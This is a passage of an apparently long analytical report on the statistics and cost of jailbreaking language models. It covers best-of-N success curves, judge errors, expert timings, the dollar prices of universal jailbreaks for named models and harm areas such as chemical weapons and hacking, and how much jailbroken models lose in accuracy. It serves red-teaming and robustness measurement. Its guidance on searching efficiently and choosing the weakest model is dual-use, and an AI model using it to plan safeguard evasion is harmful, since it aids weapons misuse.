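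Researchers usually test a set of requests, and the curve for the set is the average of the curves for the individual requests. For example, half the requests might work 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time.

| Attempts per request | Easy half | Hard half | Whole set | Prediction from the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
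| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The last column is calculated as if every request had the mean p, about 5%. At 100 attempts this gives 99% success, but the true figure is 55%. By then nearly all the easy requests have worked, so the ones left are almost all hard and their average p is below 5%. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, using the mean overestimates success at any number of attempts above one.

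A success rate at a single number of attempts can also hide large differences in effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) describe two models given the same request, where one complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both at 100%. They propose plotting success against the computing an attack has used, because some attempts use far more than others. On a small Qwen model, one automated method needed more than 17 times as much computing as another to succeed on half the requests, though both had at most ten attempts per request. The computing needed also varied up to fivefold between categories of harm within a single model, so it is realistic to assume that requests vary in difficulty.

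### How a spread of difficulties produces a power law

In a power law, failures fall in proportion to 1/Nᵇ, where N is the number of attempts and b is a constant. If b is 0.5, making four times as many attempts halves the failures, whether the searcher goes from 10 attempts to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. This is much slower than an exponential decline.

In 2024, researchers who sampled many automated variations of each request found that the average failure rate fell roughly as a power law as the number of attempts grew, on most of the models they tested. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted that this was odd, because the formula for a single request is exponential. They reanalysed the data, which covered 159 requests, and found that failures on each request did fall exponentially and that the power law appeared only in the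 average.

The power law comes from a tail of very hard requests, which remain after the easier ones have succeeded. If p is the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds, then after N attempts most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded and most with p well below 1/N have not. The share still unanswered is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the share of requests with p below any small value x is proportional to xᵇ, the share still unanswered after N attempts is roughly proportional to 1/Nᵇ.

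Schaeffer and colleagues proved a precise version of this. If the density of requests near p = 0 is C × pᵇ⁻¹, the failure rate approaches C × Γ(b) / Nᵇ, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a true power law requires a density of this form near p = 0. This explains why Llama 3 8B was the one exception in the 2024 data. Every request worked on it within the attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and failures fell faster than any power law.

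Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the idea into a forecasting method. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, which has density proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. Averaging the individual curves over this distribution gives

failure after N attempts ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] / Nᵅ

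so α is the exponent. An evaluator makes a modest number of attempts at each request, estimates α from the results, and extends the curve from the last measured point.

To test the Beta method, Feng and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per request for 12 combinations of attack, target model and automated judge. Using only 100 of the draws per request, they predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual calculation, which estimates p separately for each request, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns a p of zero to any request that failed in all 100 draws, and so predicts that the request will never succeed. In one case, the usual calculation predicted 63.4% success, the Beta method predicted 74.3%, and the measured figure was 75.2%.

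How much persistence helps depends heavily on the exponent, α. Halving the failures takes 2 to the power 1/α times as many attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, α was 0.16, so halving the failures would take about 76 times as many attempts. For another attack on the same model with the same judge, α was 0.99, so it would take about twice as many. Feng and colleagues describe a small α as a sign that risk grows quickly, but their formula implies the opposite. They also found that one attack succeeded less often than another at first but more often by 15 attempts, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for a persistent searcher.

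The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. The other three had too many requests that almost never worked or almost always did. All the tests used the same 159 requests and two target models, neither of them recent.

A pure power law also implies that every request eventually works. If some requests can never work, the curve levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes this ceiling. These requests are like dead framings and equally hard to identify, since even 10,000 failures in a row are consistent with a chance of success per attempt, p, of up to about 0.03%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a saturating exponential in the attacker's compute, which also levels off. If each attempt uses the same amount of compute, a set of requests would produce this curve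 when some never work and the rest are all equally hard.

### A real crossover or a small test set?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about what happens to the power law when the number of attempts is large. Halder and colleagues report that it can give way to exponential decline. Their formula is

failure after N attempts ≈ C × exp(−mN) / Nᵇ

where m depends on the safest requests in the population. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, m is zero and the power law continues forever. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, m is roughly that chance.

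The local exponent is the percentage by which failures fall for each 1% increase in attempts. In this formula it equals b + mN, so the exponential part starts to dominate at about N = b/m. If b is 0.5 and the minimum chance m is 0.1%, this happens at about 500 attempts.

In Halder and colleagues' experiments, results for plain requests followed the power law. When the attacker added text designed to weaken refusals, results for small models shifted to the faster decline, while those for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law. They conclude that a strong enough attack on a weak enough model removes the nearly safe requests that had been slowing the decline.

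Marco Biroli, a physicist at the University of Chicago, rejects both the power law and this reading of the crossover in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026. Any finite test set has a hardest request. Once the others have almost certainly worked, the remaining failures come from that request alone, and the chance that a single request keeps failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In the example with two kinds of request, the failures left after 100 attempts come from the hard kind, and the share of requests that still fail drops from 18% at 1,000 attempts to 0.002% at 10,000. A researcher could mistake this exponential fall for a property of the model, when it comes from the finite test set.

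Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main results come from two Qwen models and 400 harmful requests. He made 100 random variations of each request and drew 300 answers to each variation, or about 12 million per model. A separate run used 10,000 variations with one answer each. To check the explanation that the hardest request causes the crossover, he took random subsets of the requests. The crossover came later in larger subsets, as expected.

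Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with the assumption that requests' barriers follow a bell curve, where a request's barrier is the negative logarithm of its average chance of success. The share of requests still unanswered after N attempts is then roughly the share with barriers above log N. The local exponent keeps rising without levelling off, because the upper tail of a bell curve thins faster and faster.

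On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The highest values are weak evidence that the exponent drifts, because at about 110 attempts the hardest request was already starting to account for most of the failures. The 7-billion-parameter model gives cleaner evidence, because no single request accounted for more than half of its failures until after 5,000 attempts. Its exponent rose steadily from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Doubling the attempts removes about 20% of the failures at an exponent of 0.33 and about 46% at 0.89.

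Biroli then fitted each law to the first 100 variations and predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000. Depending on the model and the judge, his law was typically off by 5% to 23%, the Beta law by 25% to a factor of two, and a simple power law by 40% to a factor of 20. His law also did better than the Beta law on requests left out of the fit, although its error was large in one case where a handful of requests determined the result.

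The Beta law's errors look worse partly because Biroli measures them relative to the failures that remain. If the success rate is 99.9%, doubling the predicted failures lowers the predicted success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. On the smaller Qwen model, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point failures had fallen below 0.1%. The Beta law may be good enough for estimating the overall success rate at 1,000 attempts, but someone who cares about the few hardest requests has better reason to use Biroli's.

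The evidence against a fixed exponent is fairly strong for these models. The evidence about the crossover is less decisive, because Halder and colleagues saw it with text designed to defeat refusals, while Biroli used random variations. Biroli showed that a small test set can produce a crossover, but says only that the reported one is consistent with this. The crossover appeared only under strong attacks on weak models, but this is little evidence that the model causes it. A stronger attack also raises the chance of success on the hardest request, so a finite test set would cross over sooner. The decisive test would repeat Halder and colleagues' attacks on increasingly large sets of requests. If the crossover keeps moving to higher N, the test set is responsible, and if it stays at the same N, the model is.

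### Judges change the shape of the curve

These experiments involve millions of answers, so automated judges have to classify them as harmful or safe. A judge's false positives matter much more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of safe answers, independently each time, the probability of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, the same formula as for real successes. If f is 1%, a model that gives only safe answers would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts.

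Real judges can have error rates far above 1%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its evaluator flagged 37.9% of safe answers and passed 16.4% of hazardous ones. If those false flags were independent, a searcher who got five safe answers would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one false success. MLCommons warns against treating its absolute rates as precise and uses the evaluator to compare systems against a common reference.

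Missed harmful answers distort the shape of the curve less than false flags do. A judge that catches only half of the harmful answers halves every p, so every search seems to take about twice as many attempts. False flags give every p a minimum, even for a request the model would never answer, and that minimum makes the failure rate decline exponentially.

This seems to have happened on Biroli's smaller Qwen model. The crossover at about 110 attempts was based on labels from the Granite judge. When Biroli checked Granite's flags on the hardest requests by hand, almost all were false. With the stricter HarmBench judge, his law predicts a crossover at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment. Halder and colleagues used a Mistral model as their judge, so false flags could have contributed to their crossover too.

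The choice of judge also changes how well defended a model appears. The table shows the average number of attempts per success for a typical request, calculated from Biroli's fitted barriers.

| Model | Judge | Attempts per success, typical request | Requests with no success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Granite | 22 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 690 | 5 |
| Qwen 3B | Both must agree | 1,900 | 39 |
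| Qwen 7B | Granite | 81 | 4 |
| Qwen 7B | HarmBench | 430 | 25 |
| Qwen 7B | Both must agree | 850 | 43 |

On the 3B model, requiring both judges to agree multiplies the apparent effort by almost 90, even though the answers are the same. It also changes which model looks harder to break, at least for a typical request, from the larger one under Granite's labels to the smaller one under the stricter labels. Neither ranking is a clean comparison, because the models faced random disturbances of different strengths.

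The stricter labels aren't necessarily more accurate. The two judges agreed that about 3.8 million of the 4 million answers were harmless, but in the hand check, 3 of 96 answers from this group were harmful. At that rate, the group would include roughly 120,000 harmful answers, about four times as many as the two judges found between them. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three answers, and Biroli counted partial or degraded answers as harmful. Even so, the real effort curve could rise much faster than the strict labels suggest.

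Judge errors can change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for false flags. Repeated sampling is especially vulnerable because each extra sample is another chance for a false flag. Collecting several flagged answers per request is more reliable than stopping at the first. If 14% of flags are correct, as with Granite, and the errors are independent, ten flags would include at least one harmful answer about 78% of the time. That figure falls to about 18% for the hardest requests, where about 2% of flags were correct.

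### New variations and repeats

The discussion so far has treated all attempts alike. Biroli distinguishes the number of variations of a request, N, from the number of answers drawn from each, M. In foraging terms, each variation is a small patch, so drawing another answer from it is searching within the patch, and making a new variation is moving to another patch. These patches are much smaller than the framings described earlier, because a variation changes the request at random and adds no new idea.

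As in the one-success model, moving to a new variation is better than staying with the same one if moving takes no extra effort. In that model, 30% of variations are live, and each answer from a live variation has a 20% chance of success. With these numbers, ten answers from ten different variations include at least one success 46% of the time, compared with 27% for ten answers from a single variation, because all ten fail if that variation is dead.

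In Biroli's version, variations range continuously from good to bad. The chance that one answer is harmful is

p = exp(−a − h/T)

where a is a fixed barrier belonging to the request, h is a random barrier belonging to the variation, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The best variations have h close to zero and work with probability exp(−a).

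Repeated sampling from the same variation becomes less useful once M reaches about exp(a). Below that point, another answer from the same variation helps about as much as a new variation. Above it, the best variations have probably already worked, so further repeats mostly go to variations that are unlikely to work. For the four models trained to follow instructions, this point is between about 2 and 15 answers, based on the fitted barriers. With the HarmBench labels, it rises from 6 to about 110 on the smaller Qwen model, because even good variations work much less often under those labels.

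If a new variation takes extra effort, the best M comes from the marginal value theorem. Let r be the extra computing that a new variation needs, measured in answers. N variations with M answers each then cost N(r + M). Let q(M) be the chance that all M answers from one random variation fail, and let R(M) = −log q(M). All N variations fail with probability exp(−N × R(M)). For a fixed total cost, this is lowest when R(M)/(r + M) is highest, which requires

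R′(M) = R(M) / (r + M)

This is Charnov's condition for leaving a berry bush, with R in place of the food collected, M in place of the time in the patch and r in place of the travel time. Biroli derives it as a rule for allocating compute and doesn't mention foraging. On the smaller Qwen model, with Granite's labels, the best M is 1.3 when r is 0.1, 4.3 when r is 1, and 9.1 when r is 4. As in foraging, the best M grows more slowly than r.

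The mathematical match is exact, but it applies to the best policy for a program and doesn't show that people search this way. Most of the experiments also disturbed the model's internal representation of the request, which only someone with a copy of the model can do. The same general law held in a smaller test with random changes to the text. Biroli hasn't tested changes to the meaning of a request, which people usually make when they rephrase.

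Biroli could predict much of the difference between good and bad variations from the model's internal state before it had written a word (R² = 0.69). Someone who can look inside the model can therefore partly tell in advance whether a patch is worth searching (its information scent), but a user who sees only text has to find out by trying.

### Searchers who choose, learn and leave

These curves assume that the searcher makes the same number of attempts at every request. A malicious user who needs one particular answer can't switch to an easier request, but a curious user who would be happy with any forbidden answer can. In the example with two kinds of request, someone who picks a new request at random for each attempt has a 5% chance of success each time, and a 99% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts. The mean p gives the correct result for this searcher, although it was misleading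 for the whole set of requests. Feng and colleagues derive the same result for a stream of unrelated harmful prompts.

A searcher who learns from the replies should also succeed more often than the curves predict. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure teaches the searcher something that raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 33%, compared with 18% for someone who learns nothing. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that use each reply to write the next prompt, so his extrapolations may underestimate what an adaptive searcher can do, though a searcher who draws the wrong lessons from the replies could do worse than the curve.

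Quitting has the opposite effect. If everyone in the two-kinds example gives up on a request after 20 failures, success stops at 45%, even though persistent searchers would reach 82% by 1,000 attempts. Stopping this early is common on Crucible, the practice site described earlier, where the median user made 18 attempts in total. In a log of real users, the success curve would level off just as it would if the remaining requests were impossible. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to treat abandoned searches as unfinished rather than failed. This works only if people who quit would have had about the same chance of success on their next attempt as those who kept going, which is probably untrue of people who quit because they ran out of ideas.

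## How much effort does it take to get past today's safeguards?

Effort curves come from searches that researchers can repeat millions of times, mostly on small models. For the commercial systems most people use, the evidence is a few timings from expert testers and one large study that estimates the dollar cost of a jailbreak.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The two jailbreaks described earlier, which took ten minutes and more than seven hours, both involved biological misuse. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

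The time needed to get past safeguards can depend on both the model and the kind of harm. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that his team broke one model in about ten minutes for most kinds of harm but needed about five hours for biological misuse. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours.

| System | Kind of harm | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
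|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One unnamed model, 2025 | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 before launch, 2026 | Hacking | Hours, in some cases |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, which reports that the institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. OpenAI updated them after the test, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

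OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show how many hours an expert would need to jailbreak it.

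More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with their resistance to attacks from a Gray Swan contest. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training, which companies have aimed at a narrow range of harms. This would explain why the same model can take five hours to break for biology and ten minutes for something else.

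Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it could mislead in either direction. His testers are unusually skilled and sometimes have help that an outsider wouldn't get. For one set of biosecurity tests, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately. But hours of human work don't include work done by machines. The New York Times describes the team using a program to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused them. Getting past safeguards in six hours may therefore involve far more attempts than a person could make in that time.

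### A price in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured effort in money instead. They work at FAR.AI, the research group whose July 2026 results were mentioned at the start. They tested Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 with the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks.

Each candidate was a fixed recipe that could be applied to any harmful request. Timm and colleagues built the candidates from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. These components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

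The test used 360 requests, 72 on each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so the test had three stages. Timm and colleagues decided separately for each model and subject which candidates went on to the next stage.

| Stage | Requests per subject | Share that had to succeed |
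|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A candidate that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject. This is a less demanding standard than Anthropic's.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

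About 6% of the random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's candidates. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% of the random candidates and 46% of the expert's worked. The expert had not tailored the candidates to any model, so most of this advantage came from knowing in advance which components tend to work. In foraging terms, the expert could judge scent well before visiting any patch. The expert's candidates did best on the same models and subjects as the random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93), which suggests that expertise helped the expert exploit the same weaknesses more easily rather than find different ones.

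Repeating a request hardly ever worked. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none. For most requests, then, asking plainly had little or no chance of working, even on Grok 4.5.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before they began to answer, but almost none of those about explosives. This fits the institute's finding that companies defend biology best.

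Timm and colleagues put the price of a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, dividing what they spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks they found. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates this by claiming that $58 bought an attack that worked in every subject. The technical report counts a jailbreak that works in at least one subject, and random search found none for biology.

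### How the cost formula works

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the average price of 63 isn't quite the right measure. Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first one. Their imagined attacker picks candidates at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker pays for a full test of 103 attempts, which is enough to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. The search ends when a candidate passes. With simplified symbols, the expected cost is

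cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

The average price of an attempt, c, depends on the length of the prompts and replies and on what the company charges for them.

The expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and the fraction s that pass the quick test get the other 95. If 10% pass, the average is 17.5 attempts.

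If N is the number of candidates in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, the attacker has to try N/W candidates on average. If 50 out of 1,000 would pass, that is 20 candidates. At an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and ten cents per attempt, the search would cost 20 × 17.5 × $0.10 = $35.

D corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing distinctive in common, and would be 10 if ten equally successful candidates were all versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues argue that successes are harder to find when they are similar to each other. But an attacker who draws at random from a thousand candidates, ten of them successful, needs the same number of draws on average to find a success, whether or not the ten are similar. D seems more useful as a measure of how easily a company could block all the jailbreaks at once.

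Like the one-success model, this formula multiplies the average effort spent on a patch by the number of patches the searcher has to visit. Here, each candidate is a patch. Switching to a new candidate takes almost no effort because the attacker already has a program that produces them. The dollar figures therefore exclude both the work of building that program and the expert's time.

### What a cheap test is worth

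Timm and colleagues compared this attacker with one who skips the quick test and gives every candidate all 103 attempts.

| Model and subject | Quick test first | Full test every time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 | $719 | 7.0 times |
| Grok 4.5, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | 6.2 times |
| Grok 4.5, explosives | $164 | $925 | 5.6 times |
| Grok 4.5, hacking | $206 | $954 | 4.6 times |
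| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical | $307 | $3,300 | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, radiological and nuclear | $393 | $2,800 | 7 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, explosives | $316 | $1,900 | 6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacking | $581 | $6,200 | 11 times |

The roughly five- to elevenfold saving measures the value of information scent, which here is the early cue that eight attempts give about how the full test would turn out. A jailbreak that works 80% of the time passes this quick test about 99% of the time, while one that works 20% of the time passes about 6% of the time. The attacker therefore loses few good candidates and wastes little effort on bad ones. The saving can't exceed about 13 times (103 divided by 8), and it comes closest to that limit when almost every candidate fails the quick test.

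An even shorter test would be cheaper. Timm and colleagues varied the test's length and took the median cost across the five subjects. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $122 with three attempts, $164 with eight and $323 with 30. The cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro was also lowest with three. This agrees with the one-success model, in which a searcher who can easily switch framings should give up on each one early.

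These savings apply to an attacker who wants a reliable, reusable jailbreak. Someone who needs a single answer would stop at the first useful reply without running a full test.

### What finding nothing means

If no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead report a lower bound of $14,200, which they get from the rule of three. If something has not happened in N independent trials, we can be 95% confident its true rate is below about 3/N. After 1,000 failures, probably at most about three candidates in a thousand are universal jailbreaks, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 to find one.

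The $14,200 bound reflects the size of the test more than it reflects any particular model. It is the same for Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 on biology, although the two companies charge different prices. It is also the same for both kinds of attacker, so the calculation appears to include the cost of all 103 attempts for nearly every candidate. If almost every candidate failed the quick test, the same calculation would give a bound of only about $1,100 for the attacker who uses that test.

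This also affects the claim that the cost of breaking a model varies by more than a hundredfold. That claim compares the $58 Timm and colleagues spent per jailbreak with a theoretical bound. When the formula is used for both, the bound is about 87 times the median cost for Grok 4.5 and 36 times the median cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking held under every setting they tried, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

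The automated evaluators also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks when Timm and colleagues checked them against 600 hand-labeled responses, and they counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a candidate that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fail the final stage. In biology the evaluators missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. The absence of biology jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although ten of the expert's candidates did pass the final stage for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

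The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably aren't due to missed jailbreaks. The hand check included 100 responses from each of two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review none of the 200 was a real jailbreak.

The larger gap is that every candidate was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded programs that use a model's replies to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive, but they acknowledge that such programs can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The institute's experts could also adapt, and they broke versions of GPT-5.6 within hours. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200. The two figures don't conflict, since OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks before FAR.AI tested the released model, but $14,200 isn't a minimum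 price for every kind of attacker.

### Effort per success

A defense can make attacks fail more often, take longer, or both. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine the two effects in a single number:

cost per success = average effort per request / share of requests that succeed

If a search takes eight turns on average and succeeds on 20% of requests, an attacker needs an average of 40 turns per success. The eight-turn average includes failed searches, which run to the turn limit the attacker has set. Turns per success is the inverse of a forager's average rate of gain, so it suits an attacker who gives up on a request at the limit and moves to another. It is less useful for modelling someone who needs one particular answer.

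Miah and colleagues define the Defense Robustness Index as the effort per success with a defense divided by the effort per success without it. A value of 5 means each success takes five times as much effort. Because the index is a ratio, it can be calculated whether effort is measured in turns, attempts or rounds of revision.

One defense makes a small Llama model consider where a conversation is heading before it replies. In tests against seven automated attacks, the index ranged from 3.1 to 122. The 122 is fragile because the attack behind it succeeded on only two of 120 requests with the defense, compared with about 104 without it. That drop accounts for a factor of 52, and longer searches account for the remaining factor of 2.3. A third success would have lowered the index to about 81. The 3.1 is better supported because the attack behind it still succeeded 23 times with the defense.

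The index also excludes harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have an infinite score. Miah and colleagues report separately that their model fully complied with 93% of harmless but sensitive requests, about the same as before the training. The defense with the closest attack success rate fully complied with only 53%.

### Scoring how easy a jailbreak is to find

Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks also accounts for search effort. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale. Its discoverability score rates how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the scale also considers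 whether standard red-team effort would be enough to find the technique.

Discoverability therefore depends on both how hard the jailbreak was to find and how well it has been kept secret. This makes sense for judging risk, which depends on the effort the next attacker needs. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find would get the full score once somebody posted it. The institute's ten-minute break, for example, relied on a public weakness.

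Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale is like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying quantities. A low discoverability score therefore makes a jailbreak less severe but not harmless. Reviewers can raise the final level if the total seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

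### The cheapest adequate model

If each model is a patch and the attacker can move between them, the price of a harmful answer is

price = the lowest value of (effort to switch + effort to break), over all models that are good enough for the task

With the quick test, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs an estimated $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both models are good enough for an attacker's purposes and switching takes little effort, the attacker needs to spend only $102. That amount wouldn't change if Fable 5 became ten times harder to break. If Grok 4.5 did, it would rise only to $307, because attackers would move to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

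Attackers may not know which model is weakest. Suppose they try the four models in random order, spending up to $500 on each, and that $500 is always enough to break either of the two weak ones but never a strong one. They would try an average of two-thirds of a strong model's budget before reaching a weak one, wasting about $333. A public ranking saves them that money. Timm and colleagues withheld details of the successful jailbreaks, but the ranking itself still shows attackers where to look. The UK institute avoids this problem by leaving most of the models in its comparisons unnamed. However, a public ranking also puts pressure on the companies at the bottom, and that benefit may well outweigh the help it gives attackers.

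How often attackers switch models is unclear. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several, but it offers no data on this. In the later Gray Swan contest, where switching took almost no effort, the average participant tried only about four of the 13 models. But contestants were looking for prizes, and someone who wants a particular answer has more reason to try another model.

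Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much effort an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove these models' trained refusals and switch off any extra filters, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies people already have. FAR.AI's own study shows how available such models are. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful requests and the reference answers for grading replies.

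In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on a leading model therefore matter most for abilities that open and poorly defended models don't yet have. The safeguards give defenders time to prepare before those abilities become easy to obtain. They add little to the effort of misusing abilities that an older open model has to the same degree.

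### Do broken models still answer well?

A model is good enough for an attacker only if it still gives good answers after a jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge weapons instructions. They took harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. Then they applied eight existing jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as

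tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

where accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered. A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken has a tax of 50%.

Jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often varied widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy (the "jailbreak tax"), with losses of up to 92%. At a 92% loss, a searcher who can recognize a correct answer needs about 12 times as many compliant replies to find one.

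Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study from May 2026, measured how much accuracy newer models lose when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. At those rates, an attacker would need about 50% more compliant replies from Haiku 4.5 to get each correct answer, but only about 8% more from Opus 4.6.

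Attackers can't count on both getting past the safeguards and getting accurate answers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and several that do make the answers much worse. But one automated attack got past them on 92% to 100% of a small set of 25 harmful prompts and lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers made the answers no worse than other versions did. The UK institute likewise reports that the information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

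The study covers only Claude models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. But Anthropic would benefit if jailbreaks ruined a model's answers, so its conclusion that developers shouldn't rely on that effect is more credible than the opposite conclusion would have been.

Even with the jailbreak tax, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who needs the best possible answer may therefore gain more from jailbreaking a strong model than from using a weaker one freely.

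Timm and colleagues overstate the Anthropic study when they cite it as showing that the tax disappears as models improve. The tax remained larger for questions that require reasoning than for those that mainly require recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40% of its performance under a selection of the jailbreaks. Small errors can add up in such tasks. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 60% of the time.

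## How should a red team divide its budget?

A red team can usually think of more attacks than it has time to try. Each subject, such as biological weapons or hacking, can be framed in many ways, and each combination of subject and framing is a separate line of enquiry. The team has to decide where to start and when to move on, and at the end it also has to estimate how much it missed.

### Where to start

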